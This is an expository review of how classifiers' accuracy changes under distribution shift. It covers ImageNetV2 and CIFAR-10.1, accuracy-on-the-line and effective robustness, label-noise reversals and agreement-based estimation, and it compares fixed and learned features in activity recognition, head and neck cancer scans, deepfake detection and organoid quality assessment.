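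Nineteen university students with normal or corrected vision sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. After two practice blocks, they completed ten more, with a cash bonus for good results. Each student completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. The researchers compared the students with 58 image models and tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of the pictures.

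Only a few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognising distorted pictures. The new comparison is between the best-performing people and models, so it does not show that a typical model beats a typical person. Luck probably raised the best human scores more than the best model scores. If each person saw every combination of distortion and intensity equally often, they saw only 20 pictures per combination. Among 19 people who would each get half of such pictures right in the long run, the luckiest would typically score about 70%. Each model classified thousands of pictures per combination, so luck hardly affected its score. The models' clear lead on three distortions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though people might have done better with more time.

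High accuracy did not mean that the models saw as people do. The researchers compared the errors of people and models with the measure

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If both are right 80% of the time, e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement on 81% of pictures then gives a κ of about 0.4, which was roughly the highest value for any person and model. Some pairs were close to 0, which is what two observers with unrelated errors would produce. The researchers suspect that the models use cues such as the background, so a picture that is easy for people can still defeat a model with a higher overall score.

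## Comparing scores on ordinary and shifted data

A classifier might score 83% on an ordinary test and 72% on a shifted one. Whether that 11-point drop is a good result depends on how other classifiers do on the same two tests. For many shifts, the ordinary score closely predicts the shifted score, so the predicted score can serve as a baseline for judging new methods. This baseline can mislead when used to compare very accurate models with very inaccurate ones.

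### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the procedures used to create CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could. They released these as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

The CIFAR-10 images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 keywords. The researchers traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the same proportions in the new set. The proportions affect which kinds of object appear in each class. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked candidates using the original instructions, and another removed unclear ones. After deleting near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, they had about 2,000 images.

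For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. At least ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each grid of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given category. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The grids also contained photographs from ImageNet's validation set, so the researchers could choose 10,000 new photographs with selection frequencies similar to those of the originals.

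They then tested models from about a decade of research, including two methods that predate deep networks. Fisher vectors summarise small patches of an image with a formula that designers chose in advance, and the random-feature method compares an image with randomly chosen patterns. In both, the labels affect only how much weight each feature gets.

| Test | Classifier | Original test | New test | Loss in points |
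|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a standard network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best network on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The researchers tested their own version of Fisher vectors, and its top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs whose label is among the model's top five predictions) was 17% below the published figure. It is therefore a rough baseline for the older approach.

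Fisher vectors and PNASNet lost almost the same number of percentage points, but the relative changes in their scores differed. Fisher vectors lost 31% of their correct answers, compared with 13% for PNASNet. However, PNASNet's error rate rose by 63%, from 17.1% to 27.8%, while that of Fisher vectors rose by 17%.

The ranking of the models barely changed, and two straight lines summarise the results well (in percent):

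CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so a model that scores one point higher than another on the original test tends to score more than one point higher on the new test. The CIFAR-10 line predicts 72.0% for random features. They scored 73.1% (95% confidence interval 71.1% to 75.1%), so they do about as well as predicted.

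### Why accuracy fell

Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because a test with 10,000 photographs measures accuracy to within about one point. Later models gained more on the new tests than on the old ones, which is evidence against overfitting to the old test set. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, and if this had raised scores without improving the models, later models would have gained less on the new tests. Recht and colleagues add that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

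They also ruled out several smaller factors as the main cause of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the original test images were near-copies of training images, but this accounts for only about 0.6 points of a typical network's drop. Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at best. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%.

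The ImageNet experiment supports the remaining explanation, that the new images are harder. The researchers made two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs, using images that more workers had selected.

| New ImageNet test | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
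| Ten most often selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three tests contain correctly labelled photographs from one source. Selection frequency resembles a typicality rating, since workers are more likely to select a clear example of a category. But the frequency can also be low because the object is small or because workers did not know the category.

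Accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the matched set, which is odd because the original photographs had an average selection frequency of only 0.71. Measurement error may partly explain the drop. Suppose that, in the long run, 80% of workers select an easy photograph and 50% select a hard one. If two thirds of the original photographs but only one third of the Flickr candidates are easy, then among photographs that exactly seven of ten workers selected, 77% of the originals and 46% of the candidates are easy. Matching the measured frequencies would therefore produce a harder test.

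The new images may not be harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each CIFAR-10 test that were hardest for the models, and scored 0.8 points higher on average on the new ones. This is weak evidence, because only 115 of the images came from the new test.

### Skill and difficulty

A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how such a regular relation could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

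accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of an accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), undoes Φ. For two tests with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², eliminating s gives a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Suppose both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Then u = 1 and v = −0.35. A classifier with 50% accuracy falls to 36%, one with 80% to 69%, and one with 98% to 95.5%. The most accurate classifier loses the fewest points, although the same change in difficulty affects all three.

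The paper presents this as an illustration, not the true explanation. The illustration assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers. If one classifier relies on shape and another on background, an image of a bird in an unusual place has no single level of difficulty.

### Effective robustness and the choice of scale

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

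ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x.

The result depends on how one draws β. For Fisher vectors, the published straight line gives an expected accuracy of 1.11 × 35.1 − 20.2 = 18.8%. Their actual accuracy is 24.1%, so they seem about 5 points better.

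Taori and colleagues instead fit their line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as the probit does. As an illustration, one can draw a logit line through just AlexNet (56.5% to 44.0%) and PNASNet (82.9% to 72.2%):

logit(new) = 0.908 × logit(old) − 0.479

For Fisher vectors, logit(0.351) = −0.615. The line gives −1.036, or an accuracy of about 26%. Fisher vectors now seem 2 points worse than expected.

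*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a probit line with slope 0.946 and offset −0.309 to 50 networks. The line predicts scores on shifted data of 43.9% for AlexNet and 72.2% for PNASNet, almost exactly what they scored. Fisher vectors scored 1 point below the predicted 25.1%.

The straight line is the least plausible baseline at low accuracy, because it predicts a negative score for any model below 18%. But the curved lines are also uncertain there, since no model in Recht and colleagues' ranking falls between Fisher vectors and AlexNet. The data therefore do not show that these fixed features are unusually robust or fragile.

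### How widely the relation holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the relation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data in more than 3,000 trained models. The models included neural networks as well as nearest neighbours, logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and other classical methods. They measured how well a straight line fit the accuracies on a probit scale, using R², which is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line.

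| Ordinary data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same categories in pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Worst region in 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects, where the task is to find their position | New background textures | 0.975 |
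| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |

The classical methods followed the same line as the networks on CIFAR-10 and its variants. Training on 1,000 images instead of 50,000, stopping early or changing a network's size only moved models along the line. On some ImageNet shifts, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the line predicted the accuracy of weak models less well.

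On these tests, learned features outperformed the classical methods by about as much after a shift as before it. The classical methods mostly worked directly on pixel values, so the result may not apply to well-chosen features for tables or motion sensors, which the next section covers.

### What lifts a model above the line

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used methods intended to improve robustness. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Effective robustness on artificially corrupted images was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on natural shifts, correlating at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

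Larger and more varied training data helped most consistently, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below. Randomly removing images or categories from ImageNet's training data did not change effective robustness, so variety may matter more than the number of images.

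The gains can be much larger when the test uses pictures in a different style. On ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and other renditions, the best model trained on extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points. Some of that gain may come from training on similar pictures, as in the LAION experiments in the previous section.

The effect of pretraining also depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate but stayed on the original line. Networks fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different line from those trained from scratch. The difference may be because ImageNet includes animals photographed from more angles than in the wildlife data, while satellite images are all taken from directly above. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning were above the line, perhaps because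 they had not adapted to the details of CIFAR-10's training images.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a program uses PNASNet's answer half the time and otherwise guesses at random among the 1,000 categories. It would score 41.5% on ImageNet and 36.2% on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues' line predicts 30.4% on ImageNetV2, so the program seems almost 6 points more robust than PNASNet.

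Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a method causes in accuracy on shifted data. For the half-guessing program, it is 36.2 − 72.2 = −36 points. The two measures also conflict in real models. Networks trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points for one common network design. A useful method should improve both measures.

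### When the line disappears

Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, shows almost no linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Its training images come from three hospitals, and its shifted test images come from another hospital with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on ordinary data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on shifted data. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.40, and averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not improve it.

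Part of the reason may be that the test contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Its 85,054 images come from ten slides, so a model that handles one slide's staining badly gets thousands of similar images wrong. The researchers imitated this by making 10,000 test images from altered copies of a limited number of CIFAR-10 pictures. The linear trend was much weaker when the copies came from one or two pictures per category than when they came from hundreds. Randomly changing the colours of the tissue images during training raised accuracy on the shifted data and increased R² to 0.77, which suggests that staining matters too.

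Some artificial corruptions also weaken the relation. Adding independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the images gave 0.93.

A small example shows why the pattern matters. Suppose one classifier uses a coarse feature, such as overall brightness, whose average is +2 for one category and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 2. Another uses a fine detail with averages of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84%. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each feature, the accuracies become

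coarse feature: Φ(2 / √(2² + 1²)) = 81%

fine detail: Φ(0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²)) = 67%

Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy now have different shifted accuracies. Noise that doubled the variance of each feature would lower both shifted accuracies to 76% and keep the classifiers on one line.

An unsuitable ordinary test can also hide the relation. In an early version of the wildlife data, training and ordinary test photographs often came from the same burst of shots. Fine-tuned networks all scored high on this test, but their scores varied widely on photographs from new cameras. Splitting the photographs by date made the relation much clearer.

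### When the line reverses

Wrong labels in the training data can cause the models that are most accurate on ordinary data to be the least accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. They gave some training digits the wrong label and added colours that partly predicted the label, then trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower shifted accuracy when many were.

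The researchers also trained more than 400 networks, some with label noise, on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. The noise had a probability of 0.5, far higher than in a carefully checked data set. The same reversal appeared among the networks that fitted all of the noisy labels. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when networks trained on noisy labels stopped before fitting all of them. The misleading link with the region was therefore not enough by itself to reverse the relation.

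Their explanation involves nuisance features, details unrelated to the category, like the scratch on the platypus photograph in the earlier example. A network can use these details to fit wrong labels. Each may get only a small weight, but the weights add up.

Suppose a positive score means "bird", a negative score means "mammal", and a bird's shape adds 2 to its score. Each of 30 independent nuisance features has a weight of 0.1, and on ordinary data each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their weighted sum then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √30 ≈ 0.55, so it almost never outweighs the shape. If a shift lowers each nuisance feature by 1, together they subtract 3 on average, and most birds are classified as mammals. With only ten such features, they would subtract 1 on average, and most birds would still be classified correctly.

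More training data with the same share of wrong labels can reduce accuracy on shifted data, because the network has more errors to memorise. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, more training data always raised accuracy on ordinary data, but it lowered accuracy on shifted data when labels were noisy. Their proof requires the shift to push the nuisance features against the network's weights, so not every shift has this effect.

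### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting a line that relates accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for these labels by using agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer. On a probit scale, the line relating agreement between pairs of networks on ordinary data to their agreement on shifted data is often nearly the same as the line for accuracy. For ImageNetV2, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274.

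A designer can use this in four steps:

1. Train several different networks and measure how often each pair agrees on ordinary and on shifted data.
2. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line.
3. If the pairs lie close to the line, convert a network's ordinary accuracy to a probit and apply the line's slope and offset.
4. Convert the result back to an accuracy.

For PNASNet, the ImageNetV2 agreement line predicts 0.972 × Φ⁻¹(0.829) − 0.274 = 0.65, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, compared with the measured 72.2%. Baek and colleagues' own version of the method had an average error of at most 2 percentage points on data sets where agreement followed a line. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so a designer can treat a poor fit for agreement as a sign not to trust the estimate.

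The method is less suitable for other kinds of classifier. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of nearest neighbours, random forests and linear models followed the same line as the networks' accuracy, but agreement between models of these kinds followed different lines. Baek and colleagues do not know why networks differ in this way.

Agreement can also be high because all the models make the same mistake. In the earlier example of birds and mammals, classifiers that use only the background agree on every photograph before and after the shift, but their accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. A designer should therefore label at least a small random sample of the shifted data before relying on the estimate.

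### Reading a new result

A reader who meets a claim that a classifier is robust can check it as follows:

1. Find both the ordinary and the shifted accuracy, and find out how the researchers chose the test images. Near-copies in the training data can inflate either score.
2. Check the confidence intervals. For an accuracy p on n independent images, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), or 72.2% ± 0.9 points for PNASNet on ImageNetV2. If the images come from a few slides, cameras or people, the real uncertainty is larger.
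3. When two models took the same test, count the images that only one of them got right. If model A alone is right on 550 images and model B alone on 450, the difference of 100 is about three times its standard error of √1,000 ≈ 32, even if the separate intervals overlap.
4. Compare the model with others of similar ordinary accuracy. If there are none, calculate effective robustness on more than one scale and see whether the sign changes.
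5. Check that the method also raised shifted accuracy itself, compared with the same model without it.
6. Look for worst-group accuracy and the size of that group. In the satellite data, the worst region was usually Africa, which an average over all regions can hide. With 400 images and 60% accuracy, the interval for a group is about 5 points either way.
7. Find out how many training labels are wrong and whether the model fitted all of them. If it did, a higher ordinary score may not mean a higher score after a shift.

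## Choosing between fixed and learned features

Several studies have compared expert-designed features with learned ones for motion sensors, medical scans and tables of records, using data from new people, devices or hospitals. Neither kind is better in every case. The result depends on whether the features stay stable when the data change, and on how much information each classifier could draw on before its own training began.

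### Activity recognition

A phone or fitness band can detect whether its owner is walking or sitting by classifying readings from its accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization* (Bento, Rebelo and colleagues, 2022) compares fixed and learned features for this task on five public data sets. The recordings came from 63 people with sensors in various positions, such as the wrist, chest or ankle. The researchers converted all recordings to 50 readings per second, reduced the labels to walking, running, sitting, standing and stairs, and cut the recordings into 43,511 five-second windows.

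Each window consists of 4 × 250 = 1,000 numbers, with the overall strength of the acceleration added as a fourth channel. A software library turned these numbers into 192 fixed features, including summaries of the frequencies in the signal. Two classifiers used these features: logistic regression, which converts weighted scores into probabilities, and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Three convolutional networks learned their features from the 1,000 numbers, starting from scratch. A hybrid version of each convolutional network also received the 192 fixed features.

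The easiest test used a random 30% of the windows in each data set. The next held out about 30% of the people. In the other two, the classifiers were trained on either four data sets or only one, then tested on a data set not used in training. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over the data sets.

| Classifier | New windows | New people | New data set, trained on four | New data set, trained on one | Average of last three |
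|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fixed features | 90.5 | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Small network, fixed features | 92.9 | 87.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| Simple convolutional network | 92.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Base convolutional network | 92.1 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| Larger residual network | 92.5 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| Base network plus fixed features | 93.5 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 67.0 |

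Logistic regression had the lowest score on new windows and the best average under shift. The small network on fixed features beat all three plain convolutional networks in every column, so the low score of logistic regression comes from the simple classifier rather than from the features. It is therefore not evidence that fixed features trade ordinary accuracy for robustness.

The training data mattered more than the features. Training on four data sets instead of one raised logistic regression's score by 21 points and the base network's by 19. Switching from the base network to logistic regression gained only 3 to 6 points, depending on the shift. Four data sets contain more windows than one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety rather than quantity.

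Random splits hide most of these differences because windows from the same person appear in both the training and test data. Bento and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell from 99.85% with a random split to 85.1% when each person in turn was left out of training and used for testing. In another study, which used fixed features, it fell from 98% to about 85%.

The comparison was fair in that all the classifiers had the same training data and training procedure, and each score is an average over nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. But averaging favours methods that work with almost any settings, and the convolutional networks' results varied more. Careful tuning might improve a network's results, although tuning on data like the training data does not reliably find the best settings for a new data set. The larger imbalance was that the fixed features incorporate years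 of research on sensor signals, while the networks had to learn everything from 63 people's data.

Pretraining could reduce that imbalance. In *Self-supervised learning for human activity recognition using 700,000 person-days of wearable data* (2024), Yuan and colleagues pretrained a network on unlabelled wrist recordings from the UK Biobank health study. It recognised activities better than the same network trained from scratch, especially on small data sets. This result weakens any general conclusion about learned features drawn from the table, but it does not show that a pretrained network would beat the 192 fixed features on a new data set. Testing a pretrained network on the same five data sets would compare the two approaches more directly.

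### Checking whether a feature is invariant

A feature is invariant to a change if the change leaves its value the same. For example, the accelerometer in a phone at rest measures only gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Its three readings might be (0, 0, 9.8) when the phone lies flat and (9.8, 0, 0) when it stands on its side, but the overall strength, √(x² + y² + z²), is 9.8 both times. Rotating the phone never changes this value, so a designer can rely on the invariance without collecting any data. A network that receives only the three readings has to learn it from phones in many orientations.

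Invariance can also remove information that the classifier needs. A sensor on the thigh points in different directions when its wearer sits and stands, but the overall strength of the acceleration it measures is 9.8 m/s² in both cases. With this feature alone, the classifier could not distinguish sitting from standing still. Bento and colleagues kept the separate axes to avoid losing such information.

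Many changes are less tidy than a rotation. Moving a sensor from the waist to the ankle, for example, also makes each step look more forceful. To find out how much this matters, a designer can record the same activities under both conditions and calculate

relative drift = change in the feature's average caused by the new condition / difference between the categories' averages

Suppose the average strength of the vibrations differs by 6 m/s² between walking and running. If a new phone model changes the average by 0.3 m/s², the drift is 5% of that difference and will rarely affect the classification. If moving the sensor to the ankle raises the average by 4 m/s², the drift is 67% of the difference, and many walkers will be classified as running.

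### Measuring the size of a shift

Bento and colleagues also measured how far the test data were from the training data. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that the values in one set must be moved to match another set. For example, the distance between {1, 2} and {4, 5} is 3. They divided each distance by the distance between two random samples of the training data, so a ratio of about 1 means no detectable shift. They also used the degree of correspondence, a statistical test whose result is close to 0 when two samples probably come from different distributions.

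| Measure | Features | New windows | New people | New data set, trained on four | New data set, trained on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ratio | Fixed | 1.02 | 1.42 | 2.27 | 3.31 |
| Wasserstein ratio | Learned | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 5.71 |
| Straight-line distance ratio | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| Straight-line distance ratio | Learned | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Degree of correspondence | Fixed | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
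| Degree of correspondence | Learned | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On the fixed features, all the measures ranked the shifts in the expected order, apart from ties. On the learned features, the Wasserstein ratio still did, but the degree of correspondence did not. It was slightly higher for new people than for ordinary test windows, and also slightly higher for a new data set when the network had been trained on four data sets. It fell clearly only for a new data set when the network had been trained on one, although the base network's F1 score had already fallen from 92 to 67 with four training sets. Bento and colleagues suggest that training may change the representation so that unfamiliar inputs are represented close to familiar ones. A designer who uses a network can therefore also compute some fixed features solely to monitor the incoming data.

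### Head and neck cancer scans

Radiomics uses formulas to compute features such as size, shape, brightness and texture from a tumour that someone has outlined on a scan. These features are fixed in advance, but their values can depend on the scanner as well as the tumour.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT*, tried to tell from CT scans whether throat tumours were linked to HPV, which affects how patients respond to treatment. They used a fixed set of 103 features. For the learned features, they turned the slices of each scan into the frames of a video and used the 400 outputs of a network pretrained to recognise human actions.

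AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For 1,453 patients from a hospital in Toronto, the AUC was 0.748 with the fixed features and 0.713 with the learned features. For 81 patients from Maastricht, it was 0.549 with the fixed features and 0.700 with the learned features.

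This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The published 95% interval for the learned features in Maastricht, 0.682 to 0.717, seems to reflect variation between training runs. With only 81 patients, the uncertainty about new patients is at least 0.11 in either direction. The researchers also ran five-fold cross-validation on the Maastricht patients. If they retrained the classifiers on four fifths of these patients each time, they tested how well classifiers can learn from the features with about 65 patients, not whether a finished classifier works at another hospital.

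A good ranking of patients did not lead to accurate classifications either. In Maastricht, the classifier with learned features identified 91% of the HPV-positive patients, but only 47% of its classifications were correct overall because it also labelled more than half of the negative patients positive. Choosing a new threshold using data from some local patients might fix this without changing the features.

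Chen and colleagues think low-level radiomics features are more sensitive to differences between scanners. In the Toronto data, adjusting for scanner manufacturer raised the AUC of the fixed features from 0.724 to 0.748 and that of the learned features from 0.698 to 0.713. The gains differ by less than 0.01, so they support this explanation only weakly.

In *End-to-end prediction of clinical outcomes in head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, Rabasco Meneghetti, Ligero Hernández and colleagues (2025) used pretrained image networks to predict three outcomes two years after treatment. They trained on 1,464 patients from a Toronto hospital and tested on 606 others from the same hospital, as well as on patients from Maastricht and four other Canadian hospitals. They also fitted a model using six clinical variables: tumour stage, lymph node stage, HPV status, age, sex and treatment. The table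 shows AUCs.

| Outcome | Test patients | Fixed image features | Learned image features | Clinical facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Toronto | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Survival | Maastricht | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Survival | Other Canadian hospitals | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| No recurrence nearby | Toronto | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| No recurrence nearby | Maastricht | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| No recurrence nearby | Other Canadian hospitals | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
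| No distant spread | Toronto | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| No distant spread | Maastricht | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| No distant spread | Other Canadian hospitals | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The learned image features scored higher than the fixed ones in eight of the nine comparisons, but only the difference for survival at the other Canadian hospitals was statistically significant. The learned features also had two advantages unrelated to learning. First, the networks' input included tissue around the tumour, while the formulas used only the tumour itself. Second, the published figures are for the best of several pretrained networks on each outcome, which would inflate them if the researchers chose the networks by their test results.

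The six clinical facts predicted better than both kinds of image features in seven of the nine comparisons. They are also a fixed feature set, and many hospitals already record them. Adding the learned image score to them significantly improved survival prediction at the other Canadian hospitals, raising the AUC from 0.78 to 0.88, but usually made little difference elsewhere.

*Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* (Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar result from a blind competition to predict two-year survival. Four teams received data on 1,802 Toronto patients, and their 12 models were tested on 750 later patients whose outcomes the teams did not know. Networks that used only scans had AUCs of 0.717 to 0.766, while radiomics features alone reached 0.716. The winning model combined clinical records with one measurement from the scan,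 tumour volume, and reached 0.823. The best model that combined clinical records with a convolutional network reached 0.786.

These three studies are not independent, because they all draw on the same collection of Toronto patients. *Prognostic modeling in head and neck cancer* (Gouthamchand, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider but less direct comparison. It reviews 23 studies that tested their models on separate data. Learned features did slightly better on average, but most of the studies with the best methods used fixed features. Only one of the 23 used both kinds, so the average difference may come from the patients or outcomes that each study chose.

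### Deepfake videos

In a deepfake, a program replaces one person's face with another's. For *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features* (2021), Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues designed features that describe how people in a video blink, how their mouths and teeth look, and how much fine detail the face contains. They tested them on three collections of videos. For two of these, DFD and Celeb-DF, they could compare the results with those of four networks from an earlier paper by Bondi and colleagues. The table shows AUCs, using the best version of the fixed-feature detector for each column.

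| Detector | DFD to DFD | DFD to Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF to Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF to DFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.960 | 0.556 | 0.955 | 0.712 |
| Four networks | 0.882–0.990 | 0.754–0.842 | 0.995–0.998 | 0.554–0.795 |

Each heading gives the training collection first, then the test collection. According to the paper's abstract, the fixed features generalise about as well as networks, or better. That fits the last column, where they beat three of the four networks. But for detectors trained on DFD and tested on Celeb-DF, the fixed features were barely better than guessing, and even the weakest network scored about 0.2 higher.

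The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in scores. Siegel and colleagues used only part of DFD and Celeb-DF, including 55 real and 55 fake videos from DFD, and took the networks' scores from the earlier paper instead of running the networks on the same videos. The networks may simply have had more training data. All these scores also come from early face swaps, so they don't show how well either approach detects current fakes.

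A fixed feature can become a shortcut. The study's detector counted frames in which face-finding software found no face. In DFD, such frames were a sign of a fake, probably because the face swap had left visible errors. In Celeb-DF, they were a sign of a real video, and Siegel and colleagues suspect this was because the footage includes people filmed from the side. The feature was defined the same way in both collections, but training gave it opposite meanings, so defining a feature in advance does not determine how a trained detector will use it.

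### Brain organoids

Organoids are small pieces of tissue that laboratories grow from stem cells. Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Feature Optical Analysis for Stage- and Batch-Aware Quality Assessment*, classified 692 microscope images of brain organoids as acceptable or not. They designed 115 features for this task, such as the roughness of the outline and the amount of debris nearby. They compared these features with embeddings from two general-purpose image networks, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, which they did not train further. They fitted the same kind of logistic regression to each set of features.

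The organoids came from six batches, and the main test held out one batch at a time. The fixed features had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.782 for DINOv2 and 0.719 for ResNet-50. With so few batches, however, the 95% interval for the lead over DINOv2 ran from −0.033 to 0.154.

The stage of growth may also have affected the result. Of the 128 unacceptable organoids, 114 were in the last stage, maturation, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising older organoids. With only images from this stage, the fixed features scored 0.778 and DINOv2 scored 0.782.

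The fixed features also relied on more human work. They used outlines that two experts had checked while knowing which organoids had failed. In six of the 692 images, the outlined area had several separate parts, and all six showed failed organoids. When the researchers kept only the largest part, the AUC of the fixed features fell from 0.836 to 0.800, which removed two thirds of their lead over DINOv2. The networks received images reduced to 224 × 224 pixels and had never been adapted to organoids. Bao and colleagues say the result doesn't show an advantage over networks fine-tuned for the task.

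### Combining both kinds

A hybrid classifier uses both fixed and learned features. In the activity experiment, adding fixed features to the base network improved its average under shift from 65.3 to 67.0, but logistic regression on the fixed features alone reached 70.0. The table shows the AUCs of hybrids in the HPV and organoid studies. "Learned" means features from the video network for HPV and from DINOv2 for organoids. The HPV hybrid also used another video network.

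| Task | Test data | Fixed | Learned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV | Original hospital | 0.748 | 0.713 | 0.791 |
| HPV | Outside hospital | 0.549 | 0.700 | 0.581 |
| Organoids, all stages | Random split | 0.933 | 0.892 | 0.932 |
| Organoids, all stages | New batch | 0.836 | 0.782 | 0.885 |
| Organoids, maturation only | New batch | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.869 |

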